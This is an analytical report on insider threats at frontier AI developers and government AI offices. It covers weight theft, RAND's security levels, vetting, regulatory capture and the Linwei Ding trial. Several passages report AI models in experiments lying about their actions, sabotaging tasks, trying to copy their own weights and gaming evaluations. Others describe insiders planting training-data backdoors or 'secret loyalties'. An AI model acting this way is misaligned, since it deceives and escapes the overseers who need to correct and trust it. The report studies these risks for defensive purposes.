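# Insider Threats at Frontier AI Developers and Government AI Offices

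## What insiders at AI developers and government AI offices can reach

An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access in a way that harms the organisation or the public it serves, whether deliberately or through carelessness. Every employer faces this danger, but it is more serious for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and for the government offices that test those models and write rules for them. This is because even a few files or a few words from either can be very valuable to outsiders.

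Linwei Ding helped develop software for Google's supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said that this work gave him access to the hardware infrastructure, the software platform and the AI models that ran on them, and accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account (OODA Loop, *Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, 2024). A court has since convicted him of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

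A contractor in a government AI office may never see a data centre, but she has permission to edit a draft rule because that is her job. If she changes "any security incident" to "any material security incident", no data leave the building and no alarm goes off, but every developer in the market may end up with less to report.

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the usual broad definition of an insider: any person who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. This includes vendors and repair staff as well as employees. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) adopted much the same wording in May 2023. Until then, it had used the word only for people who exploit their legitimate access, or intend to. Comparing statistics across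 that date requires care, because NPSA's older research on insider cases used the narrower definition. The newer one covers everyone with authorised access, very few of whom will ever do harm.

For AI companies and ministries, a slightly narrower definition works better. An insider is a person whose employer or client has authorised them to access its systems, premises, people or drafts. This includes contractors and secondees (staff whom one organisation temporarily lends to another). *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) extends the idea to AI models that misuse the access a company gives them, but the official definitions cover only people.

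*Secure your team*, guidance from the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), groups insider threats by intent. Careless insiders mean no harm. NZSIS gives the example of someone who emails sensitive material to a personal account to finish a task at home, knowing that policy forbids it. Self-motivated insiders join honestly and later use their access for private ends. CISA mentions staff who want to "get even" over a missed promotion, and others who take intellectual property in the false hope that it will advance their careers. Recruited insiders act for an outsider who has, for example, paid them or threatened their families. Planted insiders take the job in order to exploit it. *AI Security Priorities* describes people who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images, sometimes with the help of "laptop farms", rooms of company laptops that make a distant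 worker appear to log in locally.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into these types. NZSIS's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026) describes a government employee who answered an online job offer and unknowingly agreed to work for a foreign state. The employee shared insights that came partly from the government job. NZSIS classes the case as an unwitting insider, which accurately describes what the employee knew, but for the foreign state it was a successful recruitment. The agency adds that such sharing can harm national security even when the insights do not come expressly from classified documents. This clearly applies to AI policy, where a paying client might want only a sense of which policy an office is leaning towards.

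### What a developer holds

The most discussed asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that if weights are exfiltrated, or moved out of the organisation without authorisation, the developer loses all control of the model, and the new holder can train away its safety measures and use it without any of the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* puts the commercial value of weights at potentially billions of dollars.

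Not everyone at a developer can copy a model's weights. Delaney and colleagues distinguish staff who can send a model queries, staff who can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) and staff who can access its weights. The size of the last group matters for security, and the research institute RAND makes reducing it a priority in the Security Levels it has drawn up for developers. Access to old models also matters if they are still highly capable, as does access to "helpful-only" variants, which are versions without the usual safety filters that developers make for testing.

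An insider may also get access to a model well before the public hears of it. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch.

As secrets, training methods and code differ from model weights mainly in size. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, and a security team can watch for a transfer that large. The insight that made the training run succeed may fit in a paragraph or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs, so controls on large file transfers do little to protect it.

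Insiders can also tamper with the data, code and automated tests that shape the next model, without taking anything out of the company. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes that legitimate access makes it easier to poison a training set or insert a trigger, a hidden pattern that makes a model misbehave when it appears in an input. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives might be tempted to build in a "secret loyalty" to themselves. It also raises concerns about junior researchers and engineers, who work directly with the data and weights and whose actions attract less notice inside the organisation. Delaney and colleagues add that such sabotage could compound across model generations, since developers now use models to help produce the training data and evaluations for their successors.

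Insiders can also reach strategic and commercial plans, which may exist mostly as conversation. Qazinform's *OpenAI engineer charged over hidden recorder* reports an allegation that an engineer hid an audio recorder in an OpenAI executive conference room, which hosted talks on research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments. The allegation is unproven.

### What a government AI office holds

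Insiders at a government AI office can reach its unpublished drafts. A company that sees a draft early can prepare its objections or products before competitors do, and an investor can trade on it. The office's enforcement plans, such as which company it means to investigate first, are useful in the same ways.

Companies' confidential submissions may be the more dangerous material to hold. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must describe to the European Commission's AI Office all the security mitigations they have implemented. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently. Delaney and colleagues want companies to also tell regulators how many people have each level of access, how those people are monitored, and what penetration tests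 found. They recommend putting this material in a confidential annex because a malicious insider could use it as a roadmap. The reasoning is sound, but the annex moves part of the problem to the regulator. An office that collects these annexes from several developers holds an account of defences across the industry, which no single developer has.

Some government bodies also test models, often before release. Their staff may have access to the model, the test questions and the results. Leaked results could move a share price, and leaked questions could spoil the test by letting a developer train its model to pass. Such tests are already fragile. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

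Finally, a government AI office holds the responses to its public consultations and the summaries its staff write of them. Altering these documents is one way an insider could change a rule without editing its text.

### How a rule gets its words

Procedures vary by country, and they are less strict for a code of practice than for a statute, but the same steps recur. Suppose an office wants to require developers to report "any unauthorised access to model weights" within three days, and someone wants to weaken that requirement.

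At the **commissioning** stage, a minister, a legislature or a senior official decides what the rule will cover. The text is short at this point, and few people can change it, mostly senior officials and their advisers. But if the terms of reference limit the rule to models "placed on the market", models that a company uses only internally are excluded before drafting begins. Outsiders will struggle to notice the exclusion because they have no earlier text to compare.

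A small team, which may include contractors, outside experts or secondees, then writes the **first draft**. Whoever drafts the text chooses between "any" and "material" and writes the definitions, which determine much of what a technical rule does. A definition of "weights" that leaves out the copies a developer saves partway through training would open a large gap. Government lawyers will read the clause, but for its legal effect. If the person who wrote the definition is the only one on the team who knows how training works, nobody else is likely to notice the gap.

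**Consultation** is the most open step. Companies, academics and campaigners read the draft and propose changes, but they can't make those changes themselves. If the office publishes the responses, anyone can see who asked for the word "material".

Next, officials or a contractor condense the responses, which may number in the hundreds, into a **summary of comments** for the people who will decide. The sentence "many respondents considered the reporting duty unworkable" might stand for forty organisations or for three companies and their trade association. A decision-maker who reads only the summary cannot tell which. A respondent could find out by checking the summary against the original responses if the office publishes both, but this is tedious and few people do it.

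The drafting team then produces the **redraft**, changing "any" to "material" for the reason given in the summary. If a comparison of the two versions is published, outsiders can see what changed, but seldom who asked for it. Otherwise, the evidence is in the file's version history and colleagues' memories. At **adoption**, ministers, commissioners or legislators approve the text, sometimes with late amendments from other departments that nobody has had much time to read. The final wording is public, and people whose proposals have disappeared have a motive to look for what changed.

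The summary and the redraft seem the most vulnerable of these steps, because a fairly junior person can have a large effect there and leave records that look like ordinary work.

### Theft, leaks, lobbying and capture

Public argument about insiders tends to run several acts together. They call for different tests.

| Act | Test |
|---|---|
| Theft | Did the person take or copy material for a use the owner had not authorised, for their own gain or someone else's? |
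| Leaking | Did confidential material go to someone who was not entitled to have it? |
| Whistleblowing | Does the disclosure concern wrongdoing or danger, and did it go through a channel that law or policy protects? |
| Open lobbying | Can those who decide on the text, and the public, see who is asking for the change and whom they serve? |
| Covert capture | Did someone with authorised access to the text hide whom they serve or what they stand to gain? |

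One act can meet more than one test. An engineer who sends an internal safety report to a newspaper has leaked it and may also be a whistleblower. Whether the engineer counts as a whistleblower depends on the report's contents and local law, and little on the employer's reaction.

Covert capture differs from theft and leaks because the insider's use of access is authorised. An employer can look for unauthorised use in a theft or leak, but a captured drafter opens the file and edits the clause as the office asked. The wrong lies in what she has not disclosed, which file access logs will not show. There is little security guidance on this. NZSIS comes closest with its category of process corruption, which includes abuse of power for personal gain and "malign influence" by deceptive or coercive means. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* (2024) has the same category but describes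 it as most often fraud, such as embezzlement.

Covert capture also differs from regulatory capture, which is the steering of regulation towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. Regulatory capture can happen in full view, for instance when only companies can afford to answer every consultation. Covert capture requires concealment, but the hidden beneficiary could be a foreign government or a private investor rather than the industry.

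In a harder case, an AI office has no one who understands training infrastructure, so a developer lends it an engineer for a year and keeps paying her salary. The office's staff list names the developer as her employer. She drafts a clause that exempts models used only internally from incident reporting. The clause benefits the developer, which keeps its best models in-house for months.

On these facts, she has a conflict of interest that the office accepted, perhaps for a decent reason, since the alternative may have been a clause written by someone who did not understand the subject. She has stolen nothing, and she has leaked nothing unless she sends the draft to the company she serves. This is not quite open lobbying, because a lobbyist has to persuade whoever writes the clause and she is writing it herself. It is not covert capture either, because the office knew whom she served. Whether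 it amounts to regulatory capture depends on whether the exemption is bad for the public, since a clause that suits a company can still be right.

The verdict would be different if she knew that her employer was about to deploy a model internally that only this exemption would keep out of the reporting rules, and said nothing. She would then have disclosed her employer but hidden what it stood to gain. Where she made the disclosure also matters. The minister who approves the clause and the campaigner who reads it do not see her name on a staff list, so they cannot allow for her interest. A note beside the clause naming who drafted it would help more, and a rule keeping her away from clauses that affect her employer would help more still.

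The evidence varies widely in strength. A conviction is the best proof of what a named person did, but convictions cover only people who were caught, and an indictment is only an allegation. Companies have first-hand knowledge of their own incidents but choose which to publish. Case statistics can show how often insiders do harm in other industries, provided the definitions match. Tests of security controls show how well the controls work against the attacks the testers thought of. Expert threat models are reasoned judgements, often about events that have not happened yet. In government, drafting records can establish that a clause changed and sometimes who wanted the change, but proving covert capture also requires evidence of the hidden interest, which usually comes from a prosecution or an insider's disclosure. Studies of policy influence can estimate an average effect across many officials,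 but they cannot establish whether a particular official was captured.

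## What threat models and expert judgement say

Much of the later writing on security at AI developers uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). Several developers had already promised stronger security for more dangerous models when it was published, but RAND noted that those promises did not yet come with concrete security measures. The report presents a threat model, a structured account of who might try to steal a model's weights, how, and how likely they are to succeed. It also grades defences against those attackers on a scale from SL1 to SL5.

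### How RAND built the framework

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and four more had previously worked at such organisations. Six came from government national security posts and six from the security industry. Only two were specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, official documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

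From this material it compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The team listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened and that the evidence was secret. RAND says that attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, though mostly against targets other than AI companies.

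The experts then helped score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of five classes of attacker. The score represents the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, widely available protections. An operation counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. A high score for bribery would therefore mean that a bribe is likely to bring an attacker closer to the weights at a weakly defended company, not that it is likely to end in stolen weights at a frontier developer.

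Experts gave estimates, saw the provisional scores, and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

### Where insiders come in

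RAND lists five attack vectors under human intelligence: bribes and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, organisational leverage, and access the organisation has approved. Bribery and extortion produce recruited insiders, and candidate placement produces planted ones.

Not all of the other 33 vectors need an insider, but RAND warns that many of the categories involve insider threats. An employee may know where a less secure copy of the weights is stored, or may be able to carry a device into a room that an outsider could not enter. RAND lists vendors with access to information under supply chain attacks, although a vendor's staff are insiders under this report's definition.

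The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve serious effort, but they did not agree on how easily a given attacker could recruit or place one. Their views varied widely on human intelligence vectors, physical break-ins and supply chain attacks, but little on ordinary hacking. RAND suggests that the experts tended to disagree about topics that are outside digital security or that academics have studied little.

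### What SL1 to SL5 claim

Each Security Level matches one class of attacker.

| Level | Operations the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial espionage organisations, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
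| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 of them a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable.

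A company can reach SL2 without planning for insiders, because the threat model for that level excludes them, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The threat model first includes them at SL3, where RAND wants developers to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and make copying hard for those who still can. RAND put employees in the same class as crime syndicates because robust protection against either costs a comparable amount. But the necessary measures overlap only partly, so a good record against hackers is weak evidence that a company could stop one of its own engineers.

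RAND sorts attacks by the resources available to the whole operation, so an insider's outside support also affects the classification. An attack by an angry employee acting alone belongs to SL3. If the same employee works for a top intelligence service, she can draw on its tools, money and patience, and the attack belongs to SL4 or SL5. A developer's claim that it "defends against insiders" is hard to assess until the developer specifies which of these attacks it means.

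Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some said weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to perhaps the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

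RAND's security levels address only the theft of model weights. They exclude the poisoning of training data and other attacks on a model's integrity, so a developer could meet SL4 and still be exposed to a researcher who tampers with the next model. They also don't cover the danger from an official who rewrites a clause.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

RAND has since applied the method to a harder case, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of improvements would need about an eighth of the computing power for the same performance.

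Insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The new report lists 44 attack vectors, and its participants rated the human ones, especially those that exploit weaknesses in a company's personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, eight of the 38 vectors for weights were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes. Many leaks of insights happen without any disloyal intent, such as when an employee gives something away in a conference talk or to a friend.

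Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of five levels for insights. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a company's claim to be "at level 4" is unclear unless it names the asset.

### Misuse without theft

An insider can also do harm by using a model without stealing it. Delaney and colleagues consider an employee who uses an unreleased model to develop a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack. They break the risk into means, motive and opportunity, and harm requires all three.

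An insider's means are their own skills plus whatever help the internal model gives beyond public models. The danger therefore grows with the gap between internal and public models. Access to the internal model adds little if a public one is just as good at virology, but it may add a great deal if the internal model is months ahead or is a version without safety filters. Delaney and colleagues want developers to measure this gap with controlled experiments, and to test whether the model refuses clearly harmful instructions even from authorised staff.

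They sensibly focus on insiders here because employees already have a login. For an outsider, the weights of an unreleased model are probably no easier to steal than those of a released one, and may be harder.

Evidence on motive would come from vetting, records of broken security rules and the number of staff flagged as a concern. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Their work is a template for company reports, and it is much more useful for deciding what a regulator should ask than for estimating how many employees have attempted an insider attack.

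### Why ordinary background checks fall short

Commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. *AI Security Priorities* argues this is the wrong information for detecting insider threats. A planted or recruited insider may have no convictions and a genuine CV. The checks miss debts that make someone easy to blackmail, contacts with a foreign intelligence service, or a relative someone could threaten. Government clearance investigations look at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and online behaviour, and a false statement can have legal consequences beyond losing the job. The paper proposes adapting parts of that system for staff with sensitive access, and repeating the checks over time because people's circumstances change after they are hired.

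The argument is persuasive about what commercial checks miss, but less so about how much security clearances would catch. Robert Hanssen at the FBI and Ana Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency both had access to highly classified information and passed secrets to foreign governments. Heavy vetting can also slow research and put off talented people, as the paper acknowledges.

The expert backing also warrants some caution. After initial interviews, 14 people scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven others rated how difficult each would be to carry out. Enhanced checks came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not make the top ten for importance. The vote determined only the ranking, and individual authors then wrote the case for each priority from their own knowledge. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit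 from some of the recommendations. They disclose this, and vetting is not among their examples of recommendations that would help the company. RAND also took the conflict into account when it put the paper through independent peer review.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes extending vetting and monitoring to AI models. It argues that AI agents in US government networks now have staff-like access and could use it to do damage, and that insider programmes written for people may miss them. In experiments, models have lied about their actions, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. The memo cautions that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to real use, though it cites occasional anomalies there too. The case for monitoring these agents seems strong, but the claim that they are "functionally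 indistinguishable" from human insiders goes too far. Much of personnel security depends on things like debts, family and fear of prison, which don't apply to AI models.

### How well protected developers are now

Public judgements from 2026 about the level developers have reached are vague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most frontier developers "might already" be implementing the measures for the lower levels. They infer this from the measures' resemblance to ordinary good practice in the industry, not from inspections. *AI Integrity* judges that most of these companies lack the specialised expertise to defend against insiders and state intelligence services, and argues for government help on that basis. Bengio and colleagues observe that security varies between developers.

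The most informative statement comes from Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report is quoted by Delaney and colleagues. The report says that sophisticated insiders remain outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's safety and security standard, and that defending against them would take more investment than it had made so far. Delaney and colleagues read "sophisticated" as including people who work with a state's intelligence service. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is more credible than a favourable claim would be. However, it covers only one developer at one date, and ASL-3 belongs to a different scale from RAND's SL3.

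*AI Security Priorities* estimates that reaching SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, will take five years or more. It argues that companies cannot get there without secure sites and counterintelligence support from governments.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND, writing earlier, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts, but the leaks show that weights can get out of a developer's control.

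A clean public record is only mildly reassuring, because it would not look very different if a few thefts had happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Intrusions of this kind often go undetected for years. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may have no reason to look, and a company that does discover a theft may keep quiet about it.

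### A former researcher's 90 per cent

Jacob Coxon spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. In October 2026, having resigned from Anthropic the month before, he told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already has spies at both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said 90%, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* reports that Coxon offered no evidence and that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim very irresponsible.

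Coxon named nobody and said he did not want a witch hunt. He said the subject comes up inside the companies, sometimes as a joke, and admitted that he is not an expert in security procedures (Infobae, *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”*, 2026).

Coxon's number reflects how strongly he believes the claim. It would be stronger evidence if one could check his past estimates against what happened. One can check a weather forecaster's 90% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days. Nobody can do this for claims about undiscovered spies, and an investigation that found none might have missed a skilled one. It is also unclear whether Coxon was reporting anything he had seen. If he was repeating what his colleagues assume, hearing the same from ten of them would add little.

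Even someone who takes Coxon's figure at face value can think any given employee is almost certainly innocent. Suppose the two companies had 5,000 staff between them, and each employee had the same independent chance *p* of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)^5000, which equals 90% when *p* is about 0.00046, or roughly 1 in 2,200.

This matters because suspicion would fall mainly on Chinese researchers. The think tank MacroPolo, whose figures the Taiwanese report cites, found that 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States came from China, while 37% were American. Coxon thought a ban on Chinese nationals would probably come, and called it a little sad because they are his friends. Triolo gave no reason in his reported remark for finding the claim irresponsible, but one sufficient reason is that it casts doubt on more than a third of these researchers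 with an unsupported figure.

The testimony still has some value because it suggests that at least some staff regard infiltration as a realistic possibility. Coxon also complained that the companies do not run background checks appropriate to a technology that might amount to a superweapon. On this point he could speak from experience, since both companies had hired him, and they could confirm or correct his account by publishing what their checks involve.

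In March 2025 his former chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he assumed foreign spies had already had some success against AI companies, and that they wanted algorithmic secrets that might be only a few lines of code. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* mentions no specific case. Amodei presumably sees security briefings that a researcher does not, which gives his view more weight, but he was also asking the US government for help at the time. Coxon later worked for his company, so the two men are not independent sources.

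### From feasible to frequent

The written expert sources overlap too. Sella Nevo is an author of both RAND reports and of *AI Security Priorities*. In 2024, RAND thanked three of Nevo's co-authors on that paper, among other experts, for their insights. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and these people may well be right. But it means that the three publications' agreement that insiders are a leading risk is closer to one well-informed group's view than to three separate findings.

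A more basic limit is that RAND's scores do not measure how often thefts happen. That depends on how many people try and how often they succeed, and the scores address only success, for a single attempt against an assumed set of defences. A low-scoring route that a determined state keeps trying can produce more thefts than a route that scores 5 but that nobody uses. A developer can learn from the scores that bribery is feasible, but not whether to expect one attempt in ten years or one a month. RAND found that its experts disagreed even more about which attackers use each route, and how often, than about feasibility.

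## Court cases over theft and espionage at technology companies

Court cases describe what particular insiders did in far more detail than expert threat models can, and the accused can contest that account. Two cases at AI companies have unusually full public records. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing designs for the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of secretly recording meetings there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in January 2027.

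### What prosecutors have to prove

Ding's case turned on the difference between two federal offences. One is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the US criminal code. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) follow the other elements of the offence:

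- The defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret without authorisation.
- He intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.
- He intended or knew that this would injure the owner.
- The secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce.

Prosecutors described Google's guards, cameras, badge readers and staff training at length because they had to show that the company had tried to protect its secrets. They would have trouble convicting someone of stealing designs that a developer had left on an open server.

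The other offence is economic espionage, under section 1831. It also requires a stolen trade secret, and the defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

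An engineer can be guilty of espionage even if he steals on his own initiative to help a government that doesn't know about him. Before the trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused because the statute doesn't require this, the legal news service Courthouse News reported. The difficulty for prosecutors is proving intent.

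### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He helped develop software that made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI training, run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him access to confidential technical documents.

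According to the indictment, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, copying them in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. In June 2022, the chief executive of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, and from about December he took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu.

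By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own Chinese company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. It proposed to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. In November, he agreed to give an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, 7% of Zhisuan in return for investment, and he pitched the company to investors in Beijing on 24 November. Five days later, he circulated a Zhisuan document that referred to experience with Google's computing platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

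Google first noticed Ding's uploads around 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. On 8 December, he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the hundreds of files in the first account.

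According to the trial account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Camera footage showed that a colleague had helped make Ding appear to be in his US office when he was in China. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

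Google logged file transfers, limited access to sensitive documents by job, compared login locations with badge records, and restricted network access for staff travelling to China. These controls did not stop an employee from uploading files for a year, although the logs preserved the evidence. Based on the prosecutors' account, Google's worst mistake came in December, when it caught him moving confidential files and seems to have relied on his word about what else he had. If Google had searched his history that week, it would probably have found the account holding the earlier uploads before he downloaded its contents.

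### What he took

Estimates of how much Ding copied vary widely. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors alleged more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the second. By the post-trial hearings, the government's total was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages seems to cover only the material that contained the alleged trade secrets. If so, that material made up about a seventh of the pages, and the rest were confidential but not part of the charges.

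The secrets fell into seven categories, including the architecture of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), details of its GPU systems, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

Someone with the files would have known a great deal about the machines that train Google's models, but could not have run the models, because the files contained no model weights. This knowledge is useful mainly to a company that already has engineers, chips and a lot of money, which is presumably why Ding was talking to investors. He told several of them that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

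RAND's Security Levels for model weights do not cover the theft of documents like these, and limits on very large transfers would do little to prevent it.

### Why the espionage verdict fell

The first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of theft. A second, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*, replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. The 14 counts therefore all describe one course of copying.

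At Ding's trial in January 2026, his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury there was no evidence that Ding meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes Fondo as saying that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

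Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. In June, he refused Ding a new trial and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He was much less sure that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government.

The thefts the jury considered took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to help the Chinese state came mostly from the following autumn. In late 2023, he applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure to an international standard. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria told them at a hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April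 from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors argued that a jury could find that Ding had planned from the start, in May 2022, to work with state bodies. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, after he had applied to the talent plan, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Fondo said that a few sentences at trial could have solved the problem.

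On 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, during the thefts, that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government".

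Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applies the ruling's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" to the theft. But less than two weeks later, Chhabria described the theft as a "systematic, brazen effort", so the phrase may better describe Ding's attempts to build a business. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), similarly concludes from the ruling that poor timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent to help a foreign state.

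The acquittal does not settle whether Ding ever hoped to help the Chinese government. His talent-plan application suggests that by late 2023 he was at least willing to say he did, perhaps to get funding. *AI Security Priorities* and many press accounts repeat the claim that he stole for China's benefit, but the conviction no longer supports it. Under the remaining findings, he was a self-motivated insider who wanted to get rich with his employer's technology, so his case does not belong in a count of state-directed espionage at AI companies.

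Other economic espionage prosecutions have failed in the same federal district. A judge there acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, in a one-page order that did not discuss her reasons, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) recounts how the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group in July 2026. Both defendants were companies rather than insiders, and their cases may have failed for different reasons than Ding's did. Even so, an economic espionage charge does not make conviction nearly certain.

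### Ding's sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a little over $189,000 in restitution. Some reports from earlier that year make it sound as though Ding faces decades in prison because they list the maximum penalties, and many of them predate the August acquittal.

Reports of the fine differ by a factor of ten, presumably because one contains a typographical error. Mint, relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives $25,000. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

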